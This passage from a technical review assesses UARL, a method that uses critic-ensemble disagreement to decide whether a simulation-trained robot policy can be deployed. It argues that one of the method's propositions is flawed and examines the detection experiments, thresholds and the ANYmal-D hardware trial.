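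On two routes through a cluttered office, the learned policy failed both times on its own. The handcrafted controller took 274 and 277 seconds, and the mixture took 135 and 117. The mixture needs no log and can respond to conditions that nobody recorded. But the robot had wheels and a top speed of 0.25 m/s, so the controller had time to correct a bad action. A walking robot may already be falling when the uncertainty rises. The mixture gives the candidate some control from the start, but it shares the gate's main weakness, which is that it depends on disagreement being high when the learned policy is wrong.

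SafeAPT begins with a large library of simulated policies, each labelled with its worst safety score across a range of simulated physics. Before every real trial, it predicts each policy's real safety score and rules out any policy whose prediction minus κ standard deviations is below a limit. (Here κ sets the level of caution and is unrelated to motor torque.) With a limit of 0.5 and κ = 2, a policy with a predicted score of 0.8 may run if the standard deviation is 0.1 (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6), but not if it is 0.2 (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4). Each trial improves the predictions. Kaushik and colleagues report finding good policies in less than a minute of real interaction, with fewer safety violations than the methods they compared it with, though they don't claim to eliminate violations. They assume that the real physics lie within a known range. UARL similarly assumes that the simulator can reach the real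 physics.

Of the methods in the table, VGDF needs the most from the target domain. Its policy collects the target data itself during training, and a model trained on those data helps select the 25% of simulated transitions whose values best match the target. H2O can instead use a log recorded in advance, which fills half of its training buffer. Training on target data does not always require more interaction than UARL does.

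In Danesh and colleagues' HalfCheetah friction experiment, H2O, VGDF and RLPD trained on the 99 target episodes and lost less reward in the target domain than UARL, which didn't train on them. Danesh and colleagues still consider UARL's performance competitive. Leaving the episodes out of training doesn't make recording them on the robot any safer. It does preserve them for an independent test, but UARL checks every round against the same log, which makes the test less independent.

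## Whether a changed environment must raise disagreement

A gate based on critic variance is only useful if the variance rises when the target domain differs from the simulator in a way that matters. Danesh and colleagues argue that it does. Changed physics, they say, force a change in the true values of states and actions, "which our ensemble variance will reliably detect". Their proof that the values must change is faulty, and a change in the values does not have to show up in the variance anyway. (These objections come from working through the formulas in the UARL paper, not from a published critique.)

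### An upper bound used as a lower bound

Let φ be a physical parameter of the simulator, such as body mass, and φ_t the same parameter in the target domain. For one fixed policy, Q_φ gives the true values in the simulator and Q_t the true values in the target. Proposition 4.3 of the UARL paper claims that

largest |Q_t − Q_φ| ≥ γ(L_R + L_T‖Q_t‖)/(1 + γ) × |φ_t − φ|.

The left side is the largest difference across all states and actions. L_R is an upper bound on how fast the reward can change between states and actions, and L_T is an upper bound on how fast the next state can change as φ changes. ‖Q_t‖ is the maximum rate at which the target values change between states and actions. If the proposition were true, any difference in mass would change at least one value by an amount at least proportional to that difference.

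The proof starts from the target values Q_t and recomputes their Bellman targets with the simulator's physics. The largest change this produces is the mismatch, M. M is at most the gap between the two value functions plus γ times that gap, so the gap is at least M/(1 + γ). M is also at most U = γ(L_R + L_T‖Q_t‖) × |φ_t − φ|. Both bounds are correct, but the proof then substitutes U for M and concludes that the gap is at least U/(1 + γ). This doesn't follow, because U is only an upper bound on M. Even when U is large, M may be zero, and the first bound then allows the gap to be zero too.

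The constants show the same mistake. A reward that changes at a rate of at most 1 also changes at a rate of at most 10, so 10 is also a valid L_R. Using 10 instead of 1 raises the supposed minimum gap, although nothing about the robot has changed.

Theorem B.7 in the same paper uses U the right way round:

largest |Q_t − Q_φ| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × (L_R + L_T‖Q_t‖) × |φ_t − φ|.

This result is sound if the physics and the policy both vary smoothly. It implies that a small error in the simulated mass can change the values only a little, but not that a large error must change them at all. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real contacts can violate the smoothness assumption, in which case the bounds hold only piecewise. For example, when a walking robot's foot barely clears a step, the next state is very different from when it barely catches the step.

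A small example is enough to refute Proposition 4.3. Take a system described by two numbers, x and y, both between 0 and 1. At every step x halves, y is multiplied by φ, and the reward is x. With γ = 0.9, the value is

x + 0.9 × 0.5x + 0.9² × 0.25x + … = x/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82x.

Let φ be 0.1 in the simulator and 0.5 in the target. The value doesn't depend on φ, so the true gap is zero. L_R and L_T can both be 1 here, and the proposition then implies a gap of at least 0.9 × (1 + 1.82)/1.9 × 0.4, or about 0.53. With L_R = 10, this lower bound rises to about 2.2, more than the largest value anywhere in the system.

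Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Proper Value Equivalence*. If the state splits into parts x and y, and the values depend only on x, then a model can give y arbitrary dynamics and still produce the right values. This freedom is an advantage for them because they were looking for simpler models to plan with. They also show that there is no gap exactly when one Bellman update with the model's physics leaves the policy's true values unchanged, which means M is zero in the notation above.

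Proposition 4.3 can therefore be corrected by keeping M. The gap lies between M/(1 + γ) and M/(1 − γ). But M depends on how much the next states differ in value, so a difference in mass alone does not determine it.

An earlier paper, *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), helps explain why values are a weak test of a simulator's physics. It treats two models as equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. As the set grows, fewer models pass, until only a perfect model is left. UARL's critics all estimate one function for one policy, so many wrong simulators would produce the same values. The choice of policy also matters. In a three-state example from Grimm and colleagues, a wrong model gives the right values for every deterministic policy but wrong values for some policies that choose at random, because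 only those can go back and forth between two of the states.

A defender of UARL can reply that the change in y is harmless, so an alarm would be false. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that the gate detects out-of-distribution environments, because Danesh and colleagues define those by the environment's parameters, not by the reward the policy earns.

The variance might rise in this example anyway. Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, the simulator moves to (0.5, 0.1), while the target moves to (0.5, 0.5). Critics that haven't learned to ignore y could disagree about (0.5, 0.5) because the state is unfamiliar, even though its value is about 0.91 in both domains.

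### A changed value with unchanged variance

As an example of a harmful change, suppose the log records a robot near the top of a ramp and the motor command that pushes it up the last stretch. This action gives an immediate reward of 50 in both domains. In the simulator, it also takes the robot to its goal, which adds 150 after discounting, so the action's true value is 200. On the real ramp, which is slippery, the robot falls and the episode ends, so the true value is 50.

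The change comes after the logged state and action, as with the sagging robot in the case for checking transitions. If two critics predict 198 and 202 for this state-action pair, their predictions therefore have a variance of 4 in both domains. The fall ends the episode, so the critics have no later action to score.

Repairing Proposition 4.3 doesn't help here. With M = 150 and γ = 0.9, the repaired bound correctly implies that some value must differ by at least 79, yet the variance hasn't changed at all. The same problem arises without a sudden fall that breaks the smoothness assumption. If φ is the probability of a slip, the true value declines steadily from 200 to 50 as φ goes from 0 to 1, while the variance stays at 4.

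A theorem can therefore guarantee that a changed environment raises the variance only if it assumes something about which states appear in the log. Proposition 4.3 makes no such assumption. It concerns the largest gap over all state-action pairs, and that gap may occur at a pair the trusted controller never visits.

Danesh and colleagues connect variance to error with the decomposition from the case against ordinary ensembles, in which the critics' average squared error equals their variance plus (Q̄ − Q_t)², the squared error of their mean. In the ramp example, the mean is 200, the variance is 4 and the true value is 50. The average squared error is therefore 4 + 150², or 22,504, of which the variance contributes 4.

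By the decomposition, high variance proves that the critics are inaccurate. If two critics predict 180 and 240, their variance is 900, so their average squared error is at least 900 whatever the true value is. High variance doesn't prove that the physics changed, because the same equation holds with the simulator's true value in place of Q_t, and badly trained critics can disagree even in a familiar environment. Critics with low variance may be accurate or inaccurate. A change in physics changes the other term in the decomposition, (Q̄ − Q_t)², and calculating that term requires the true value in the target domain.

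Proposition B.3, which states that sufficiently high variance after successful training indicates an out-of-distribution environment, has a similar limit. Training makes the variance small in familiar conditions, so a large variance must come from unfamiliar ones. This is plausible for states and actions like those in the nominal data. But a gate that approves a policy relies on the opposite inference, from low variance to familiar conditions, which holds only if every important change produces high variance. The proof supports this only with the assertion that in a very different environment the critics "will not have converged to a common prediction", which itself needs proof.

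Danesh and colleagues concede in Proposition B.4 that low variance is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the target is in-distribution, unless training has covered the full range of physical parameters. The critics may happen to agree in regions where they had no training. The proposition describes the method more accurately than the summary of the theory, which calls variance a rigorous signal that certifies out-of-distribution conditions. Even the claim that low variance is necessary depends on the critics having trained on states and actions like those in the log.

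True values can also differ widely within the training range. Suppose an action is worth 230 with a light body and 170 with a heavy one, and the critics train on both without being given the mass. They all learn a value near 200 and agree, which is the intended result of domain randomization. Yet Proposition 4.3 would imply a gap in disagreement between any two of those environments, because it requires only that their parameters differ. Even if the proposition were true, that gap would not distinguish familiar physics from unfamiliar physics.

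According to Proposition B.2, a policy trained in the source must also be suboptimal in an out-of-distribution target. The proof relies on Proposition 4.3, but would fail even if that proposition were corrected, because values can change without changing which action is best. For example, if extra weight lowers the values of two actions from 10 and 6 to 7 and 4, the first action is still better.

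### How far the diversity term separates the critics

The argument so far applies to any critic ensemble, but UARL also trains its critics to miss their own Bellman targets on data from altered simulations. Whether the resulting disagreement is large enough to detect depends on how that training is done.

The penalty falls from about 0.61 for a critic 0.01 from its target to about 0.000004 for one 0.05 away. If the values are around 200, two critics at 199.95 and 200.05 both get almost no penalty, and their variance is only 0.0025, compared with 4 for the critics in the ramp example on familiar data.

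The weight λ complicates this, because UARL adjusts it to keep the diversity term at about 10% of the total loss. Suppose the nominal error averages 0.9 and the prediction for every altered transition is 0.05 from its target. Then λ rises to about 27,000, and the diversity term still pushes the predictions strongly away from their targets. Now suppose one prediction in a hundred is only 0.01 from its target and the rest are 0.05 away. That one prediction supplies nearly all of the diversity term, so λ is only about 16, and the push on it is more than 30,000 times as strong as the push on each of the others. The adjustment can stop critics from settling on their targets, but it doesn't guarantee any useful distance between them.

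Critics can also move away from their targets without moving away from each other. Two critics with a target of 200 can both move up to 200.05, where the penalty on each is small and their variance is zero. If their targets are 200 and 200.1, the diversity term can remove the existing disagreement by moving one critic up and the other down until both predict 200.05.

On ANYmal-D, Danesh and colleagues used two critics with a shared target, the lower of their two predictions, so both critics' predictions moved away from the same number. If each moved up or down at random, they would move the same way half the time, whereas ten critics would all do so only once in 512 cases. But a network's predictions usually vary smoothly across states, so two critics that move the same way at one posture will probably do so at similar postures too.

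Repulsive deep ensembles address this directly by training their members to differ. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the repulsion acts on the networks' predictions, not only on their weights. Under such a rule, two critics that both moved to 200.05 would still be penalized, but their variance would still be the same for the successful push and the fall on the ramp.

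Another problem is that, for states and actions found in both the nominal and repulsive data, the diversity term is most active where the change in physics matters least. The same behaviour policy initially collects both datasets, so they will share some ordinary postures and commands, at least approximately. Suppose the ramp example is one of them. The critics learn from the nominal data to predict 200. In the altered simulation, the robot falls and the target is 50. A critic that predicts 200 is already 150 away from that target, so the penalty is practically zero and does not push the critics to disagree. If the altered physics instead made no difference to the outcome, the target would be 200 in both datasets, and the term would penalize the critics for a correct prediction.

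Critic disagreement should work better for detecting states that occur only under the altered physics. If heavier bodies sag into postures that the nominal body never reaches, the nominal data contain no examples of those postures that would make the critics' estimates agree.

*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports related difficulties with repulsion outside reinforcement learning. Forcing members to differ on the training data can reduce performance, because it inflates uncertainty at points where independently trained networks would be confident. The choice of repulsive samples also strongly affects where the uncertainty estimates are valid. In UARL, disagreement about heavy, sagging bodies therefore might not extend to bodies that slip. DENN's imitation experiment showed that forced disagreement about colour could carry over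 to shape, but the loss does not ensure that it carries over to every physical change.

Very unfamiliar states may make the critics' predictions more similar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards a constant. This constant is close to the best single prediction that could be made without seeing the input, which for a network trained on squared error is the average training target. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on the network's fixed constants.

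Kang and colleagues found this pattern across eight datasets of images and text. Some of their networks predicted rewards, somewhat as a critic does, with 1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If robot critics behave the same way, and the average target in training was 150, they may all predict about 150 for a robot lying on its back. Their variance would then be low because the state is so unfamiliar. But the researchers studied high-dimensional inputs, didn't test critics, and found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool a network. A robot's state may consist of only a few dozen joint and body measurements, so the effect could be weaker or absent there. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that variance keeps rising as conditions get stranger.

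### An assumed link between variance and distance

Danesh and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that critics disagree more as the simulator gets further from the target. Under their Assumption B.8, critic variance has a positive covariance with the distance between the simulator's parameters and the target's, for any subset of the training data.

Taken literally, the assumption can't hold, because transitions from a single simulator setting are all at the same distance from the target, and the covariance of anything with a constant is zero. A charitable reading is that variance tends to increase with distance across *different* settings. That is plausible, but Danesh and colleagues point out that it can fail if all the critics converge on the same biased estimate, for example at the middle of the randomization range. Such a shared error would let a bad policy through the gate.

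The argument in Proposition B.9 is that, under this assumption, UARL's replay weights bring the training data closer to the target on average. This is correct for repulsive data, but the weights move nominal data further from the target. Suppose two nominal transitions have variances of 4 and 16 and come from simulated bodies whose masses differ from the real one by 1 kg and 3 kg. This fits the assumption, because the more distant body has the higher variance. The unweighted average distance is 2 kg. UARL weights nominal transitions by their variance, which raises the average to (4 × 1 + 16 × 3)/20 = 2.6 kg. Weighting by the inverse of the variance, as UARL does for repulsive data, would lower it to 1.4 kg.

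This doesn't affect the gate, and the replay buffer may still help for other reasons, as it seemed to in the Ant and HalfCheetah experiments. But it weakens Theorem B.10, which guarantees a nearly optimal policy in the target domain after enough samples and training. The theorem's error bound includes a term for the limits of the critic network but none for any remaining difference between the simulated and real physics. If the real robot is heavier than every simulated one, collecting more simulated data won't remove that difference.

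### When disagreement would rise

A changed environment can raise disagreement only through the states and actions in the log. If a heavier body sags after one step and keeps walking, the critics score the sagging posture at the next step and can disagree about it. But if the robot slips only in sharp turns, a log of straight walking contains nothing new for them to score. Sontakke and colleagues described this problem.

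The critics must then produce different estimates in the new states. This is most likely if the diversity term has already separated them on similar states, or if their different starting weights still affect their estimates there and their targets are independent. It is less likely if they share a target or drift towards the same constant. Mittag and colleagues say only that models trained on the same familiar transitions *often* disagree more where data are thin or the dynamics have shifted.

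Two studies of models that predict future observations, not rewards, give some idea of how often this works. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the dynamics model of a robotic world model and found that disagreement tracked prediction error within individual simulated runs. The weakest correlation was 0.58 after controlling for how far ahead the model was predicting, so the relationship wasn't merely due to predictions getting worse further ahead. This is good evidence that disagreement can identify when a model is going wrong.

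*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement ranked a world model's errors fairly well when actions came from the policy the task was built around, with a correlation of 0.678, but the correlation was only 0.027 with random actions. The ranking also got worse when either the starting situations or the later actions moved away from the training data. If critics behave similarly, their disagreement should be most useful for a target just outside the simulated range and less dependable for one far beyond it. UARL's gradual widening of the range could help by bringing its edge closer to the target, provided it varies the right parameter.

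Finally, such states must make up enough of the log to raise its average above the threshold. In the earlier log of 100 pairs, one variance of 900 wasn't enough to block the policy, but three would have been.

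## How well disagreement separated shifted from familiar conditions in experiments

No theorem guarantees that changed physics will raise the critics' variance, so the case for UARL depends on experiments. In tests by Danesh and colleagues, critics trained with the diversity term usually disagreed more under changed conditions, while ordinary critics often did not. But the paper presents these results as plots, without an AUROC or an error rate, and most of the tests are easier than the gate's actual task.

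### One property at a time

Most of the tests use bodies from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Danesh and colleagues changed the body's mass, the floor's friction, or the random noise in the starting position, one at a time. They trained with five random seeds, and each plot shows the critics' variance over 100 runs. If the detector works, the curves for training conditions stay below a threshold and the curves for altered conditions lie above it.

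The most detailed test uses the four-legged Ant, with its mass multiplied by 5, 10 and 15. At first, only the original mass is familiar. One round of fine-tuning makes the fivefold mass familiar too, and a second does the same for the tenfold mass. UARL, built on AWAC, separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at all three stages. DARL did so only at the first. EDAC separated them strongly after one round of fine-tuning but rarely after two, and PBRL and RORL mixed up familiar and unfamiliar masses.

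EDAC uses ten critics and UARL uses two, so a larger ensemble was evidently not enough to separate the conditions reliably. EDAC's training term makes critics disagree on unfamiliar actions, but here that effect did not reliably extend to unfamiliar masses. Still, EDAC and DARL each succeeded at one stage without UARL's diversity term, so critic disagreement can sometimes reveal a much heavier body without it. The comparison may be unfair to DARL, because the plot shows critic variance for every method, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed DARL to measure distance from the training data.

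It isn't clear how much the last stage proves. Danesh and colleagues list four masses for Ant, and by that stage the first three are familiar, so only 15 times the original mass is unfamiliar. But UARL also takes its repulsive data from the next mass up. If the plots use only the listed masses, the critics had just been trained to disagree about the condition they were tested on. The first stage is more informative because its repulsive data come from five times the original mass, so any disagreement at 10 and 15 times must have generalized from that data.

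These changes are also very large. The robot in the opening example was 10% heavier than its simulation, while Ant was at least 400% heavier. Other detectors are much worse at detecting small changes. When Mittag and colleagues multiplied every change of state in a simulated lunar lander by 1.15, PEDM had an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.93 when they multiplied by 2.2.

HalfCheetah is a better test of whether disagreement can detect small shifts, because its mass rose in steps of only 5% of the original. Danesh and colleagues say that UARL excels on Ant and HalfCheetah in particular, which suggests that it can detect fairly small changes too. An AUROC for the 5% step would be more informative than one for five times the original mass.

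The detection plots cover two algorithms (AWAC and CQL), four bodies and three properties, for a total of 24 combinations. There are none for the third algorithm, TD3BC, or the fifth body, the one-legged Hopper. EDAC, DARL, PBRL and RORL appear only in the test of Ant's mass. The other 22 or so plots compare UARL only with the same algorithm without the diversity term.

The starting-noise tests show whether critics disagree about unfamiliar states, because extra noise puts the body in an unusual posture at the beginning of a run without changing the physics. For Ant, training runs began with almost no noise, and the most altered setting was the simulator's normal one.

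Danesh and colleagues got similar results with a simulated ANYmal, which they trained with PPO, a common trial-and-error algorithm, both with and without the diversity term. They then ran it with a payload outside the training range and, separately, on a floor more slippery than any in training. With the diversity term, the critics' variance cleanly separated the familiar runs from the altered ones. With plain PPO, the variance curves overlapped heavily. This is good evidence that the diversity term works as intended, because the two critics shared a Bellman target here and should disagree little without it.

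In these ANYmal tests, the candidate policy itself ran in the altered simulation, so its critics could score any stumbles it made. Separating shifted from familiar conditions is harder for the gate, because it relies on the trusted controller's log, which may contain no stumbles.

### The same property in training and in the test

Every test changed the same property that varied in the repulsive data. For example, critics trained to disagree about altered masses were tested on altered masses. With three properties, there are nine possible pairings of repulsive data and test, and the plots cover only the three in which the property matches. The other six matter more for a real robot, because the engineer doesn't know in advance which property differs from the simulator.

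An engineer could easily test critics trained on altered masses by having them score runs on a slippery floor. DENN's success with colour and shape gives some hope that the critics would do well, but results on small images are a poor guide to changes in mass and friction.

The tests also do not cover two changes at once. For example, a robot carrying a battery pack on a wet floor is both heavier and more likely to slip.

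Five seeds are also too few to show how often a pair of critics fails by chance. If one pair in four gave no warning, all five would still succeed about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Scoring more runs with the same critics doesn't help, because a flaw in one pair affects every run it scores.

### Friction that changes during a run

The best test of whether disagreement spreads beyond the repulsive data uses the HalfCheetah critics with a nominal friction of 0.5 and a repulsive friction of 0.6. Danesh and colleagues raised the friction from 0.5 to 0.8 during a test run and left it there. The variance of UARL's critics rose sharply past the threshold. Since 0.8 is three times as far from the nominal value as 0.6, the forced disagreement evidently extended well beyond the repulsive data.

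The variance of the critics in H2O, VGDF and RLPD stayed within its usual range, and Danesh and colleagues conclude that these methods fail to detect the change. But all three had trained on the target episodes, so this floor was not new to their critics, and a good detector should not have flagged it. A fair comparison would exclude the target episodes from every method's training data.

The second difficulty is that many detector scores change over a run even when nothing is wrong. For example, a lunar lander starts in the air and ends on the ground, and a learned model's predictions often get worse around contact. This complicates the simplest way to test a detector when a fault begins partway through a run, which is to compare its scores before and after the fault. Mittag and colleagues examined this problem in OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026.

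Suppose a detector's score is 2 in the first third of every run and 5 afterwards, with or without a fault. Every late score is higher than every early one, so the AUROC is 1, although the detector hasn't responded to the fault.

*Matched-time evaluation* removes this effect. For each faulty run, the researchers make a twin with the same random seed and no fault. They then compare the two runs' scores at each step after the fault begins. In the example, both scores at step 300 are 5, so the AUROC drops to 0.5.

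This made a large difference to one of the eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, the Lyapunov detector, which measures how fast nearby paths separate. Its average AUROC was 0.90 with the simple comparison and 0.54 with the matched one. PEDM fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.87. Mittag and colleagues also scored clean runs as if a fault had begun at step 166. Although these runs contained no fault, the Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.81, and disagreement among models that predict the next state also did better than chance, at between 0.64 and 0.68.

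In their later study of six environments, Mittag and colleagues found that eight of fifteen detectors significantly separated the late parts of clean runs from the early parts. PEDM and their own detector, ACTI, were among the eight, but ensemble disagreement was not, so its drift on the lunar lander may not be typical. The benefit of giving the detector the robot's actions also depended on the comparison. It seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and no twins, but the gain was 0.01 with twins and ten policies per environment.

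In the friction test, high variance late in the run therefore doesn't prove that the critics detected the switch. A sudden rise at the moment of the switch is much better evidence, because drift is usually gradual. HalfCheetah's critics may also drift less than a lander's, because HalfCheetah repeats the same gait throughout a run and never lands.

The timing of the switch could show whether drift explains the jump in variance, but Danesh and colleagues describe that timing in two ways. In their text, the friction changes at a random step between 600 and 800, while in the plot's caption it changes at step 650. If the step is random and the variance always jumps just after the change, drift cannot be the cause, because drift doesn't depend on when the friction changes. If the friction changed at step 650 in every run, a regular event at about that step could produce the same plot. Rerunning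 each episode with the same seed and constant friction would distinguish these explanations, and is easy to do in a simulator.

The tests on Ant and ANYmal are less vulnerable to drift because they compare separate familiar and altered runs. A rise in disagreement that occurs in both doesn't help to tell them apart.

### Three versions of the threshold

Danesh and colleagues describe the threshold for the critics' variance in three ways, and the three do not agree.

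The first threshold is the 5th percentile of the variances from 100 familiar runs, and anything above it counts as out-of-distribution. Taken literally, this rule would flag 95% of familiar data. An alarm for unusually high variance needs an upper percentile, so the intended threshold was probably the 95th, which would flag 5% of familiar data.

The second is a 95% confidence interval of the familiar variances. A confidence interval usually describes the uncertainty about an average and narrows as data accumulate. With 100 runs, its upper end is only about 0.2 standard deviations above the average, so if the variances followed a bell curve, about 42% of familiar runs would exceed it. For ANYmal, Danesh and colleagues refer to a 95% "envelope" of the familiar variance, which fits the percentile reading better.

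The third is a formula:

τ = σ² + zσ/√N.

Here σ² is the average variance on familiar data, N is the number of critics, and z is about 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Danesh and colleagues state that variances on familiar data fall below τ at least 95% of the time. But the formula adds a variance to a standard deviation, so how strict the threshold is depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10.

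Suppose the gap between two critics' predictions on familiar data follows a bell curve centred on zero. The table shows the effect of rescaling the rewards, which leaves the robot and its task unchanged.

| Rewards | Average familiar variance | τ from the formula | Familiar data above τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.9% |
| Original | 4 | 6.3 | 21% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 400 | 423 | 30% |

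With the original rewards, the true 95th percentile is about 15.4. It would rise and fall with the average, so using it as the threshold would give a 5% false-alarm rate in every row. An engineer should therefore take the threshold from the sorted variances for familiar conditions instead of using the formula.

### Fifty alarms in a normal run

Even a threshold at the 95th percentile of familiar steps is too low for an alarm that can sound at any step. About 5% of familiar steps exceed it, so a clean run of 1,000 steps produces about 50 false alarms, and an operator would soon stop reading them. Mittag and colleagues set nearly all their detectors' thresholds this way and measured false alarms on about 5% of clean steps, as intended.

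The false alarms will probably cluster, because successive states resemble each other. There would then be fewer than 50 separate warnings, but some would look like sustained faults.

One solution is to calibrate on whole runs. The engineer records the highest variance in each of 100 familiar runs and sets the threshold just above the 95th-lowest value. Only about 5% of familiar runs should then cause any alarm, but detection is slower. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's threshold was the highest score on familiar data held out from training. PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm after the fault began. Runs had 334 steps left at the start of the fault, and a run without an alarm counted as 334. The simpler detector based on a few statistics of recent states had an AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps.

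Slow detection is a serious problem for a monitor on a moving robot, which may fall before the alarm sounds. It matters less for UARL's gate, because the critics score a completed log.

The gate has a different calibration problem. In UARL's algorithm, the critics' variance over the whole log has to fall below τ. If an engineer averages this variance across the log but sets τ from the variances of single steps, the test is far too lenient. In the example with the original rewards, familiar steps have an average variance of 4 and a 95th percentile of 15.4, so a log with an average variance of 12, three times the normal level, would pass. A better threshold is an upper percentile of the average variances of many familiar logs. With logs of 1,000 steps, that threshold might be only a little above 4.

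The rule for the real ANYmal required every trace from the log to lie below the threshold. If the threshold is a 95th percentile of single steps, this rule errs in the opposite direction, because almost any familiar log would contain a few steps above it. The log that Danesh and colleagues approved may have come from unusually calm walking, or the plotted traces may be averages over several steps.

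UARL also recomputes the threshold, τ, after each round of widening. Some adjustment is necessary because new critics have different levels of variance. But if the wider range is harder to learn, the critics' variance on familiar data rises, and τ rises with it. For example, if the log's variance stays at 20 while τ rises from 16 to 25, the policy passes even though the critics disagree about the log as much as before. An engineer should check both that the log's variance is below τ and that it has fallen.

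### The comparisons still to be made

The detection tests compare UARL only with methods for training policies, not with detectors that check transitions. Mohamad Danesh, who worked on UARL, had studied such detectors earlier. In 2021 he and Alan Fern published benchmarks for detecting changed dynamics and tested methods based on prediction error. Running PEDM on UARL's altered simulations would show whether critics add anything to a model that predicts the next state.

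A plain classifier would be another useful comparison. UARL's critics were trained on examples of altered physics and ordinary critics were not, so we should expect UARL's critics to respond more strongly to altered physics. An engineer could train a network just to tell the same nominal and repulsive data apart, much as Eysenbach and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish source from target transitions. If this network detected a friction of 0.8 as reliably as UARL did, the critics would be an unnecessarily complicated way to use the data. If UARL did better, that would be evidence for measuring disagreement about value.

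No independent group appears to have replicated UARL's detection results, and no published benchmark seems to test how well critic disagreement detects changed physics. The evidence therefore consists of one research group's plots, for tasks and shifts that the group chose itself. Such limited evidence is normal for a method first described in July 2025, but it is weak support for using the method as a safety check.

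Replication should be practical, because Danesh and colleagues have released their code and OOD-RL-Bench accepts any detector that can learn from familiar runs and return one score per step. The benchmark's detectors normally train only on clean runs, so someone would have to extend it to supply repulsive data to UARL and at least some of the competing methods. It would then produce the AUROC, false-alarm rate and detection delay that the UARL plots lack.

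## Whether low disagreement shows that a policy is fit to deploy

Even perfect detection of changed physics would not be enough to decide whether to deploy a policy, because a robust policy can still work after a shift and a bad one can fail without a shift. The UARL gate nevertheless allows a policy to run when variance on the target log is low. This assumes that low variance predicts acceptable performance, which requires separate evidence.

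Once the critics are trained, their variance doesn't depend on the candidate policy whose performance it is meant to predict, because the logged states and actions come from the trusted controller. An engineer could replace the candidate with a policy that locks every knee, keep the critics, and get the same passing result. The candidate affects the variance only during training, when the critics' Bellman targets use its actions. Danesh and colleagues rule out the most obvious failures by also requiring good performance in simulation. This doesn't exclude policies that walk well in simulation and badly on the robot, which are the ones the gate is meant to stop.

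### Disagreement and reward over three rounds

Danesh and colleagues tested the link between variance and performance on the simulated Ant with altered mass. They trained UARL versions of AWAC and CQL in three rounds, each with a wider range of masses. After each round, they computed the critics' variance on the target log, then ran the policy in the target simulation whether or not it had passed the gate, and recorded its *return* (the total reward from a run). For both algorithms, the variance fell and the return rose as training went on. They call this a strong negative correlation and conclude that variance on the log is "an effective proxy for policy performance".

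Running the policies without the gate was the right design, because it shows how policies that the gate would have vetoed perform. But every round also brought the training masses closer to the target. Training on a wider range of masses should both improve the policy at the target and make the critics agree more about the log, even if their variance contained no information about which policies are good. Ranking the three policies by round number alone would have given the same order.

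The invented figures below show how misleading such a trend can be. Each cell gives a policy's variance on the log, followed by its return.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 26; 1,900 | 28; 2,000 | 30; 2,100 |
| Round 2 | 16; 2,900 | 18; 3,000 | 20; 3,100 |
| Round 3 | 6; 3,900 | 8; 4,000 | 10; 4,100 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* between two orderings is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between variance and return is −0.8 across all nine entries and −1 across the averages of the three rounds. But within every round it is +1, so an engineer who picked the policy with the lowest variance in a round would get the one with the lowest return in that round.

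A better test would hold the stage of training constant. An engineer could train 20 policies from different random seeds through the same rounds and the same masses, then compute the variance among each policy's own critics on the same log. The engineer could then run all 20 in the target simulation, which needs no hardware, and compare their ranking by variance with their ranking by performance. Before ranking the variances, the engineer should divide each by the same critics' variance on familiar data, because policies that earn more have larger values and so tend to have larger variances. With 20 policies, a correlation beyond ±0.45 would arise by chance only about 5% of the time.

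Danesh and colleagues also describe a "sharp performance cliff at the variance threshold". An engineer could use such a cliff to choose the threshold, but three rounds give only three average values per algorithm, too few to distinguish a cliff from a steady decline.

### The trial on ANYmal-D

For the trial on the real ANYmal-D, Danesh and colleagues first trained a policy in the Isaac Gym simulator, running 4,096 copies of the robot at once and varying the mass added to the trunk from −1 to 1 kg. The robot walked steadily in simulation, but the critics' variance on the ten recorded runs of the default controller exceeded the threshold, so the gate rejected the policy. The researchers widened the mass range to −3 to 3 kg, fine-tuned the policy for 1,000 steps and checked the same runs again. The variance then stayed below the threshold on every run. They also widened the range of floor friction,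 in steps of 0.5, until the policy passed that check.

The approved policy then ran on the robot for the first time, walking in 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo with a 3 kg payload. It followed its velocity commands and completed every run, and no motor overheated or drew too much current.

The trial is much weaker evidence for the gate. Danesh and colleagues write that the high variance "correctly vetoes deployment", but they report no hardware run of the vetoed policy. That policy might have overheated the motors within a minute or walked as well as its successor, so the trial can't show that the veto was right.

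The payload makes the veto harder to interpret. Three kilograms lies outside the first training range and at the edge of the second, so an engineer who knew the intended load could have rejected the first policy by comparing that load with its training range. If the default controller carried no payload in the logged runs, something else must have raised the variance, perhaps the way the controller walked. The simulator's default range of −5 to 5 kg would also have covered the load, and the paper reports no hardware run of a policy trained on that range. The trial therefore shows that the second, narrower range was enough, but not that the gate's choice was better than the default.

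Three successes also provide little evidence about how often the policy would fail. If each surface counts as one independent trial, a policy that fails 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on all three.

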